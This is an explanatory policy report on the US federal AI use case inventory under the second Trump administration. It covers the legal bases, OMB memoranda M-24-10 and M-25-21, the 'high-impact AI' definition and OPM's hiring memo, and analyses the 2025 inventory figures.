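# The US Federal AI Use Case Inventory under the second Trump administration

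## Which reporting duties survived the change of administration?

The US federal AI use case inventory is a yearly public list of use cases, the specific ways federal agencies use artificial intelligence or plan to use it. Each agency draws up its own list and posts it on its website. The agency's Chief AI Officer, who oversees its use of AI, maintains the list. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on AI, sets the questions and the schedule, and later combines the public lists into one file.

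The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory, for example, includes a "Hurricane Score" that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) calculates for people whose cases it manages outside detention. The score estimates how likely a person is to abscond, based on patterns in earlier cases, and people with higher scores get closer case management. ICE classed this use as one that affects people's rights. It also warned that the system might give high scores to people who are unlikely to abscond, and that unrepresentative training data might make it perform poorly. The entry described what ICE had done about those risks in one general sentence about error analysis and monitoring. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticized this as too little information.

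### The legal basis before 2025

The inventory began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020, in the last weeks of his first administration (Federal Register, 2020). The order gave a council of the agencies' chief information officers 60 days to set a format. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI, and had to do so again every year. Within 120 days of finishing its list, an agency had to publish it as far as practicable, and had to plan either to bring each AI application into line with the order's principles (including accuracy, safety and transparency) or to retire it.

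The order has no end date. It does not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or the independent regulatory agencies. It also excludes research and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

A president can revoke an executive order, but Congress also wrote the inventory into statute with the Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022 as part of that year's defense authorization law. Section 7225, which appears in the notes to Title 40 of the U.S. Code, requires the OMB director to have agency heads prepare an inventory, share it with other agencies and make it public. The Act exempts the Defense Department from this section and intelligence agencies from all its provisions, but it covers independent regulators.

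On October 30, 2023, President Biden added to agencies' duties with Executive Order 14110, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). This much broader order set over 100 requirements for agencies, including better reporting of AI use cases. In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to identify the AI uses that affected people's rights or safety, apply minimum safeguards to them, and stop using any system that could not meet the safeguards. OMB issued the memorandum under Biden's order, but also under two statutes, the Advancing American AI Act and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI.

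### January to April 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked a long list of Biden orders. Order 14110 appears in section 2(ggg), according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

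Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, though many accounts credit Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Trump signed three days later. Trump's notice to the Speaker of the House, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), names 14148 as the revoking order. So does the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The text of 14179 refers to 14110 as already revoked. It required White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under 14110, and it gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10.

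Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not by itself cancel the guidance OMB had issued under it. M-24-10 stayed in force for another ten weeks while the administration reviewed it.

The inventory was never at much legal risk, because it predated Biden's Executive Order 14110 and neither Executive Order 13960 nor section 7225 depended on that order. Soon after the revocation, Just Security concluded that Homeland Security still had to publish its list under Trump's 2020 order, 13960, and the statutes, and that M-24-10 still applied "at least for now". It was less clear how much each entry had to contain. Section 7225 requires a list of current and planned uses but has almost nothing on what entries must include, and it leaves the manner of publication to the OMB director, so a list of only names and purposes might have satisfied it.

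On March 6, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) published a letter to OMB director Russell Vought and Michael Kratsios, Trump's assistant for science and technology. The seventeen signatories, among them the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked the two officials to uphold M-24-10 and keep the inventories "at their current level of detail". They chose arguments that a Republican White House might like. They noted that Trump had started the inventory, and argued that it helped taxpayers check that agencies spent money wisely, helped agencies see which AI projects worked, and showed vendors what the government needed. They also cited low public trust in AI, which they expected disclosure to improve.

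On April 3, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, rescinded and replaced M-24-10. The new memorandum kept the inventory requirement. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community must list its AI use cases at least annually, send the list to OMB and post a public version. The memorandum cites both Executive Order 13960 and the Advancing American AI Act as its bases, and a footnote on the Chief AI Officer's duty to maintain the inventory cites section 7225 of the Act. It also replaced the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety.

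It is hard to tell whether the letter made any difference. The statute required OMB to keep a list, but OMB could decide how much detail to ask for. It kept most of the Biden-era questions and dropped some.

### The statutory duty runs out around the start of 2028

Section 7225 has a time limit. The OMB director had to require the inventory within 60 days of enactment, "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The Act became law on December 23, 2022, so the 60 days ended on February 21, 2023, and the five years end on about February 21, 2028. Counting the five years from enactment would give December 23, 2027. The later date fits the text better, because Congress explicitly wrote "five years after enactment" into the Act's sections on AI contracts and pilot projects but not into this one.

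The two-month difference could matter because agencies published their 2025 lists in early 2026. If OMB keeps to that calendar, the 2027 lists will come due in January 2028, between the two dates.

If the statutory duty lapsed and Congress did not renew it, Order 13960 and M-25-21 would still require an annual inventory. Both are easier to remove than a statute, because a president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Order 14110, and OMB can rewrite its own memorandum. The AI in Government Act would not replace the lapsed duty, because it contains no inventory requirement. It requires OMB to update its AI guidance every two years for a decade and agencies to post plans for complying with that guidance.

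The independent regulators would be in the weakest position because Executive Order 13960 never covered them, so only M-25-21 would still require them to publish. The Federal Reserve Board already treats the memorandum as its main authority. Its *AI Use Case Inventory* page cites M-25-21 and the AI in Government Act but not section 7225. The Environmental Protection Agency, which the order does cover, cites 13960 and the Advancing American AI Act in its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

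### What agencies had to report for 2025

M-25-21 has only a short paragraph on the inventory and leaves the rest to later instructions, which OMB issued in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) had based the annual inventory on a statute, section 7225, and on Biden's Order 14110. For 2025, OMB kept the statute, replaced Biden's order with Trump's Order 13960, and added M-25-21.

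The public first learned of the new instructions from a leak. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described a version dated June 27, 2025, which OMB had circulated within the government but not published. FedScoop found the process broadly similar to the one under Biden, but slimmer. It also noted that Lynne Parker, who had played a major part in setting up the inventory during the first Trump administration, was back in a senior post at the White House science office.

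OMB had put its instructions online in earlier years but did not initially do so this time. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* pointed out that this left the public without an agreed set of deadlines and criteria for checking the agencies. OMB later fixed this, and by February 2026 the GitHub page for its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* directed readers to a folder of reporting instructions.

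All agencies except the Defense Department and the intelligence community must report their AI use cases. An agency that uses no AI has to tell OMB so and post a public notice saying the same. The Defense Department is exempt only from the inventory. It must still report any waivers it grants and publish summaries of them, a requirement from which OMB exempts only the intelligence community. A waiver is a written decision by a Chief AI Officer that excuses a particular high-impact use from one or more safeguards. On paper, the public could therefore learn of a Defense Department waiver without seeing an inventory of the department's AI.

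Agencies must list AI uses that are in development or acquisition, in a pilot, in full operation, or retired since the previous list. A retired use stays on the list for one more year, and the agency may then remove it. These rules apply whether the agency built or bought the AI, and whether the AI stands alone or is part of a larger system. An agency that is unsure about a use should "err on the side of inclusion".

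AI that is part of a national security system or used within the intelligence community is exempt from the inventory. This can exclude parts of an otherwise civilian department. Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis belongs to the intelligence community, so the department's 2024 list included none of the office's tools. Yet Just Security reported that the office had developed AI to analyze Americans' social media posts and may have been using it.

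Basic and applied research is also exempt, with three exceptions. An agency must list research AI if the research aims at a particular application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operations. Without these exceptions, an agency could avoid listing a live system by calling it an experiment.

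**What agencies report only in aggregate.** OMB drew up a list of 20 common tasks for which an agency need only certify that it uses AI. Several are trivial, such as booking travel, setting reminders and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. Others cover a good deal of ordinary office work:

- writing first drafts of documents and summarizing long reports;
- transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings and interviews;
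- generating code and managing security controls for information systems;
- searching agency information with a knowledge retrieval system.

OMB says that requiring a separate entry for every use of off-the-shelf software is impracticable, but that its statutory obligations do not allow agencies to omit such uses entirely. This part of the inventory is therefore based more on the Act than on Order 13960, which exempts AI embedded in common commercial products.

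The arrangement is sensible for phone unlocking but less so for drafting and summarizing, because one line on a form can cover a chatbot that thousands of employees use for purposes nobody has listed. An agency must still list a use separately if the agency itself determines that it is high-impact, even if the task is among the 20.

An agency sends OMB its full list of AI uses, then decides what to remove from the public version. It may withhold a use if publishing it would conflict with the law or governmentwide policy, and OMB cites the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act as an example. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not let an agency withhold a use merely because the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. If withheld uses have waivers, the agency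 must still publish how many such uses there are and how many requirements it has waived for each.

These are good rules, but outsiders can hardly check whether agencies follow them, because they cannot judge an entry that is missing from the public list. The 2024 inventory is not reassuring. Customs and Border Protection gave identical boilerplate on risks for every rights- or safety-impacting use that had no extension of the compliance deadline, writing that the details "may be law enforcement sensitive". One of those uses was CBP One, a mobile app for asylum seekers. Just Security observed that the Department of Homeland Security had published extensive details of the app's AI in a privacy assessment months before.

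### The delayed timetable, and the 2026 inventory

Under the June 2025 version of the instructions, agencies had until November 4 to send their inventories to OMB and until December 2 to publish them. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, so the first deadline passed while it was closed. OMB moved the submission deadline to December 22, 2025 and the publication deadline to January 28, 2026. Federal Chief Information Officer Greg Barbaccia, who said in December that there would be no "major delay", told FedScoop that OMB was allowing for the holidays as well as the shutdown.

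The postponement did not change the April 3, 2026 deadline for agencies to have safeguards in place for high-impact AI and publish summaries of their waivers. As a result, the public had the inventories for about nine weeks before that deadline, instead of the four months in the original plan. OMB also told agencies to update their inventories to reflect compliance with the April deadline. OMB's revised instructions still place those updates "after December 2, 2025", a date left over from the first timetable.

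Some agencies missed even the later date. The EPA first released its list on February 10. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory in March, more than five years after Order 13960 (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

As of early December 2026, OMB had not published instructions or dates for the 2026 inventory. They may still exist, since in 2025 the instructions circulated inside the government well before OMB posted them. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) says the agency has submitted its updated inventory "to OMB for 2026", but the page is undated and may well refer to the 2025 list, which was due in January 2026.

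M-25-21 requires agencies to inventory their AI uses at least once a year, even if the instructions have not yet been issued, and auditors are holding agencies to it. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general recommended that the agency set up a process to collect all its AI uses and update the list "at least annually", and the agency accepted. According to Bracken, the inspector general had found a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was not on the SBA's list. If the next deadline falls a year after the last one, the next public lists would be due by January 28, 2027.

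## What counts as high-impact AI, and what follows from the label?

In M-25-21, Vought classes AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions". Those decisions or actions must also have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- a person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
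- their access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information.

The definition applies to a particular use of AI, so an agency has to look at what the AI produces in that use and what its staff do with the result. A language model could be high-impact when it ranks applicants for a federal loan, but not when the same agency uses it to draft press releases. The AI's technical sophistication doesn't matter. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law review article on M-24-10 and M-25-21, Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out that both memoranda cover simple statistical models, such as a set of logistic regressions that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to score veterans' health risks.

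The list of effects is broad, and any one of the four adjectives is enough, so most disagreements are about "principal basis", which neither memorandum defines. OMB wrote "a" principal basis, not "the", so a decision can have several. OMB also says that an agency can find a use high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But it adds in a footnote that AI can play a part in a sensitive decision without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for that decision. Agencies therefore have to judge how much the output counts in each decision.

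### How agencies assign the label

M-25-21 lists 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- traffic control systems, and robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people;
- patient diagnosis and treatment;
- facial recognition by law enforcement, and its risk assessments of individuals, such as ICE's Hurricane Score;
- risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry or asylum;
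- decisions on federal loans and benefits, and the detection of fraud in government services;
- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal in federal jobs.

If a use falls into one of these categories, the agency must treat it as high-impact unless it determines that the use does not meet the definition. In that case, an "appropriate agency official" must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision at any time. The list of categories is not exhaustive, so the agency must also apply the definition to uses that are not on it.

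The procedure produces three labels. A **high-impact** use needs the minimum risk management practices. A use **presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact** needs a written justification, but the memorandum requires no safeguards for it. A use that is **not high-impact** needs neither a justification nor safeguards.

The label also determines how much the public learns about a use. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared three years of inventories and found that in 2025 agencies had to answer the questions on testing, training, monitoring and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. An agency that decides a use is not high-impact therefore does not have to apply the safeguards or answer the questions about them.

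### What agencies must do with high-impact AI

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices.

1. **Testing before deployment.** The agency tests the AI, identifies the expected benefits and plans how to reduce the risks. If a vendor will not provide access to the model or its data, the agency has to test it from outside, for example by submitting queries and examining the outputs.
2. **An impact assessment.** This document covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs, and potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It also sets a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
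3. **Ongoing monitoring.** The agency tests the AI and has people review it periodically, "where feasible", to catch harmful effects and changes in the system or its data.
4. **Training.** Operators learn to interpret the output of the particular system they use and to manage its risks.
5. **Human oversight.** The agency ensures suitable oversight and accountability and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
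6. **Remedies or appeals.** People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process can serve.
7. **Feedback.** End users and the public can comment on the use, "where appropriate", and the agency takes their comments into account.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it can keep the rest of the computer system running.

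There are two exceptions to the practices. The first is for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the Chief AI Officer certifies and tracks. The agency must let people who interact with the AI opt in and out "when possible", and must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so the exemption depends heavily on the Chief AI Officer's judgment.

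The other way is a waiver, which the Chief AI Officer must grant personally. After a written risk assessment of the particular system, the officer has to find that following a practice would make the AI more dangerous to people's safety or rights overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer then reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertifies it every year, and the agency publishes a summary.

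### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10, which OMB published as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), already used "principal basis" in both of its definitions. It defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organization that had a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on rights, opportunities or access to services. M-25-21 keeps almost all of this.

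The safety definition changed more. The earlier version covered AI that produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, with "the potential to significantly impact" safety. M-25-21 omits "potential", which makes it easier to argue that a system with a small chance of causing great harm falls outside the definition. It also omits harm to the climate and environment. Friedler and Selbst still think the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, and that seems right based on the definitions alone.

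The presumptions also changed. M-24-10 presumed that a listed use affected rights or safety if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. M-25-21 applies its presumption to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, but that is the same question the agency must answer to determine whether the use is high-impact. Under a literal reading, the presumption never covers a tool that influences a hiring decision without being a principal basis for it, so the agency could label the tool "not high-impact" without publishing a reason. Agencies have not consistently read it that way, since they would then have little use for the middle label, but the wording allows it.

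OMB also shortened the list. M-24-10 had 28 entries, with medical uses appearing under both rights and safety. The entries missing from M-25-21 include election infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, child custody, the selection of people for financial audits, and all the education entries, such as detecting cheating and deciding eligibility for student aid. These uses can still be high-impact under the definition, which mentions access to education, but an agency no longer has to explain why one of them is not.

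Rebutting a presumption also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment of the specific system, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision and notify the Chief AI Officer. The memorandum's main text requires the officer to give these decisions to OMB only on request, but its closing table of deadlines calls for annual reports.

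The table compares the safeguards themselves.

| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required; agencies should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Required; adds costs and a signature accepting the risk, omits the rule on outweighing |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
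| Monitoring | Three practices, with human review at least yearly | One practice, with "periodic" human review |
| Operator training and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeals | Rights-impacting AI only | All high-impact AI |
| Public input | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI only | An option to submit feedback, for all high-impact AI |
| Testing for disparities between groups | Rights-impacting AI only | Dropped |
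| Notice that a service uses AI | Required | Dropped |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights-impacting AI only | Dropped |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting AI only, with exceptions | Dropped, except in pilots "when possible" |

Waivers are not in the table because the test for them hardly changed. M-24-10 and M-25-21 both use the phrase "unacceptable impediment", although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes that standard as more permissive than the one under Biden. The pilot exemption is new, as the paper says. M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but did not exempt them as a class. M-24-10 did let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, which M-25-21 does not offer.

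The loss of notice matters for the inventory in particular because M-24-10 used inventory entries as public notice and required them to describe systems in plain language. When people interacted with a service that relied on AI and was likely to affect them, the agency also had to tell them so and give them a way to find any public documentation in the inventory. It also had to notify people of adverse AI-based decisions, such as a denial of benefits. Under M-25-21, people may have a right to appeal, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell them that AI was involved.

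M-25-21 has only a partial substitute for M-24-10's requirement to test for disparities. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, to reduce disparities that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and to stop using the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 requires agencies to cover potential effects on civil rights in the impact assessment and to monitor for effects that may violate civil rights law, but an agency could do both without comparing error rates between groups.

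Friedler and Selbst find it hard to tell in some places whether OMB changed the policy or only edited the text, since it cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700 and some of the lost material was repetitive. They conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, because the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared completely. They also cite a 2025 executive order in which Trump called the doctrine of disparate impact unconstitutional. Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking rule can be illegal if it harms one group more than others. They say Trump's claim misstates current law.

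The administration has since gone further in federal hiring. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department said the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through disparate-impact liability. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to the guidelines from its personnel regulations.

### One category or two?

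The argument for a single category is that it is simpler. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that had asked OMB to uphold M-24-10, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that one category would probably be "significantly easier" for agencies because they make only one determination. The change also benefits the public, because a person harmed by a system that counted only as safety-impacting had no right to an appeal under M-24-10 and may have one now.

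The argument against merging the two categories is that rights and safety need different protections. Testing can show that a braking system works, but someone wrongly refused a benefit needs to know about the decision and have a way to contest it. Langevin links the loss of the proactive duties on discrimination, notice and opting out to the loss of the rights-impacting category. Friedler and Selbst see a shift from individual rights toward managing risk in general, similar to the EU's AI Act, which also puts safety and fundamental rights into one "high risk" class. The merger also removed information from the inventory, because the 2024 labels showed whether a use affected rights, safety or both.

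Simplicity is a good reason to merge the categories under one label, but it does not justify cutting notice and disparity testing. OMB could have kept both wherever AI affects individuals, just as it kept appeals "when appropriate".

### The dispute over "principal basis"

In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, two researchers criticized the phrase. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the 2025 inventory, said many agencies had relied on the phrase to explain why a listed use was not high-impact, and called it "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who wrote the law review article with Andrew Selbst, said it made little technical sense because high-impact AI often informs a person who then decides. She thought it might confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and said it would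 be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

This criticism applies equally to the Biden administration's wording, and Friedler contributed to M-24-10. Her alternative is closer to the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House paper she helped write, which covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. Her alternative would be easier to apply but would cover far more, including a search tool that helps a caseworker find the right regulation. OMB removed the old presumption's phrase "significantly influence", which was a reasonable compromise.

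The inventory gives some support to the critics. Das and colleagues found two 2025 entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. The Justice Department also used the same sentence to justify all 32 of its "presumed but determined not" entries. That sentence essentially restated the definition and denied that the use met it, without describing how staff use any of the systems. Das and colleagues also point to tools that sort cases for quick approval or closer scrutiny. This sorting affects the outcome before anyone reviews the case, even if a person makes every final decision.

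OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo dated August 27, gives the fullest official interpretation of "high-impact AI." In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, said OPM wrote the memo because agencies were "being overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and Starr argued that human resources staff bear the risk of using AI while others get the benefit.

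In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM does not claim that human oversight is enough by itself; the independent review matters because it supplies "the decision's own justification". OPM calls the test "functional, not formal", and says that agencies must treat a use as high-impact if officials merely ratify what the AI produces. OPM consulted OMB on the memo, but these are OPM's opinions, not OMB rulings, and each agency remains responsible for its own determinations.

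Anex-Ries replied the next day in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be labeled high-impact. His main example was OPM's treatment of AI that assesses and summarizes candidates. He also stressed that the label only requires commonsense safeguards and does not ban a tool. OPM makes the same point.

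OPM looks at what justifies the decision on paper, while Anex-Ries looks at what influenced it. An official can read an application carefully, write a sound justification and still be swayed by the score at the top of the page. M-24-10 required training against this tendency, known as automation bias, but M-25-21 does not mention it. OPM's test also depends on the review being genuine. Testing, training and monitoring are good ways to check that, but they are among the safeguards an agency no longer has to apply once it decides the review is good enough.

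### A tool that scores job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a federal job and an AI tool scores their résumés. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, so the tool is presumed to be high-impact, at least as OPM reads it. The decision also has the kind of effect the definition requires, because it affects access to employment. The only remaining question is whether the scores are a "principal basis" for the decision, which depends on how the office uses them.

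If staff open only the 30 highest-scoring applications, the score alone eliminates the other 370 applicants, and the use is high-impact under any sensible interpretation, including OPM's. The agency must then apply all seven practices or obtain waivers.

Suppose that an official reviews all 400 files. The tool links each score to the applicant's answers and to the agency's crediting plan, which sets out how many points each qualification earns. The official confirms that the plan yields that score and bases the decision on the underlying record. OPM would typically not consider this use high-impact. The agency would have to document its reasons and publish a summary, but it could skip the seven practices. If nobody could trace how the tool reached its scores, OPM would probably call the use high-impact even if an official certified every result.

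The weak point is that OPM lets the official check how a score came about "in summary form". With hundreds of applications and pressure to hire faster, that check could become a formality. Regardless of the label, OPM still requires agencies to verify that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly, that people with disabilities can use the process, and that applicants can seek reconsideration if the agency finds them ineligible.

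ICE was more cautious about its own résumé screener, which it labelled high-impact in January 2026. It had retired the tool by July, a month before OPM's memo came out, though it could have kept using it with the required safeguards in place. Das and colleagues found that the tool was already in use, but its public entry did not describe the potential impacts, with only a note that they "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". Under OPM's reading, an agency that adopts a similar screener today could decide that it is not high-impact, as long as officials independently review the applications. M-25-21 would then not require an impact assessment.

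## What does the 2025 inventory show, and can it be compared with 2024?

On April 14, 2026, OMB released the consolidated 2025 inventory of 3,611 AI use cases. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, agencies labeled 445 of them (about 12%) high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

The table covers the five agencies with the most uses, plus Homeland Security. "Flagged" means rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and high-impact in 2025. The 2025 figures match those in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally built from OMB's file.

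| Agency | Uses, 2024 | Uses, 2025 | Flagged, 2024 | Flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 447 | 4 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 0 | 1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 367 | 145 | 215 |
| Energy | 79 | 340 | 3 | 29 |
| Justice | 240 | 314 | 124 | 114 |
| Homeland Security | 183 | 238 | 34 | 55 |
| All agencies | 2,133 | 3,611 | 351 | 445 |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security together have 86% of the high-impact uses. Health and Human Services has only two, which FedScoop found surprising for a department with a public health mission. The department flagged only four uses under the Biden rules, so its count was already low before the high-impact category existed.

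Science is the largest subject, with 758 uses, followed by administrative functions (424), information technology (394), law enforcement (285) and health and medicine (272). Agencies left the subject blank for many entries. The 2024 inventory used different categories, the largest of which was "mission enabling", so the subjects are hard to compare across years.

Many of the 3,611 uses are not in operation. Agencies reported 1,479 in development or acquisition, 440 pilots, 1,040 in full operation and 314 retired. The other 338 have no standard stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than doubles* (2026) gives 1,818 uses "deployed or piloted". That figure seems to include the 338, because it equals the total minus the retired uses and those in development or acquisition. The number of pilots and deployed uses could be as low as 1,480.

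Reports also differ on how many agencies took part. Government Executive and Global Government Forum give 56, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and AI Analytics count 41. The 3,611 individual uses come from 41 agencies, and the larger number probably includes agencies that reported to OMB but had no individual uses to list. The US International Trade Commission, for example, had nothing to report beyond off-the-shelf products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026).

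Those 41 agencies differ greatly in size and in how much AI they report. Brookings found that large agencies, those with about 15,000 or more employees, reported an average of 211 uses each, up from 114 in 2024. Small agencies, those with fewer than 1,000 employees, averaged five, up from four. Brookings also warns that the inventory does not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

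### Growth of 105%, 70% or 51%

News outlets reported two growth rates because they used different totals for 2024. On December 17, 2024, the day after agencies' submissions were due, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. By January 23, 2025, the total had risen to 2,133, entirely because OMB had added four agencies: Justice (240 uses), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

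Government Executive and Global Government Forum used the December total, which gives growth of 105%. But that 2024 total excludes Justice, which the 2025 inventory includes. The January total gives a better figure of 69%, which FedScoop rounded to 70%.

NASA's reported increase inflates even the lower figure. Its count rose from 18 uses to 425, but NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. She attributed the increase to more comprehensive reporting, including research and development uses that NASA had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%.

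OMB's instructions support NASA's explanation. In OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), the exemption covered research and development as a whole, including work to "devise new applications using available knowledge". For 2025, OMB narrowed the exemption to basic and applied research, except research aimed at a particular application for agency use. An agency with many research projects could therefore have far more to report without starting any new ones.

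The Energy Department may be a similar case. Its list grew from 79 uses to 340, and the department had attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to clearer rules on what counted as research. Leaving out Energy as well as NASA lowers growth to 40%. Excluding Energy is probably too strict, because some of its new entries may be new uses.

But OMB also moved many ordinary commercial tools out of the main file, which lowered the 2025 count because some uses that would have counted individually in 2024 no longer do. When FedScoop asked whether the increase came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

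NASA's research projects also account for more than a third of the fall in the share of uses flagged as high-impact, from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. Without NASA, the share still fell from 16.6% to 13.9%, which could suggest that other agencies applied the new label more sparingly.

### How the questions changed

The public file has 36 fields in 2025, down from 62 in 2024. The cut is smaller than it looks because eleven of the 62 fields in Das and colleagues' list were boxes for explaining an answer such as "other" or "no". Agencies also gave up to four dates for each use in 2024 and now give one.

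OMB added questions on whether operators of a high-impact system have had training, whether the system has a fail-safe, and why the agency decided that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. It also brought back a question on the type of AI, which it had dropped in 2024. Agencies now choose from a fixed list that includes generative AI and computer vision. Nearly all of them answer, although "classical machine learning" is less specific than the methods some agencies named in 2023.

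The questions that OMB removed include:

- whether the AI can act without direct human involvement in ways that significantly affect rights or safety;
- how the agency notifies people that a service uses AI;
- whether people can opt out in favor of a human;
- what the agency has done about differences in performance between demographic groups;
- whether staff could get the computing resources and developer tools they needed.

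M-25-21 had dropped the duties to give notice, offer an opt-out and test for disparities, so it is unsurprising that OMB stopped asking about them. OMB also dropped the question about human involvement, which is harder to explain because M-25-21 still requires human oversight. In 2024, more than 60% of the answers to that question were that the AI could not act alone. The new question about fail-safes only partly replaces it, because a system can have an emergency stop and still make decisions that nobody reviews.

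The computing questions, since dropped, were more useful to managers than to the public. In 2024, about one in five entries reported no central process for obtaining infrastructure or no way to request computing resources. Das and colleagues see a broader problem with dropping the questions, because agencies often justify AI by the staff time it saves but no longer have to report what resources the system itself requires.

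OMB asks about safeguards only for deployed high-impact uses, which makes some statistics misleading. AI Analytics reports that about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses have no answer on testing, monitoring or appeals, but only about half of the 445 were deployed, so many of the missing answers were not required. The gaps are still large among deployed uses. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of them, and Brookings found that more than 85% lacked at least some required information.

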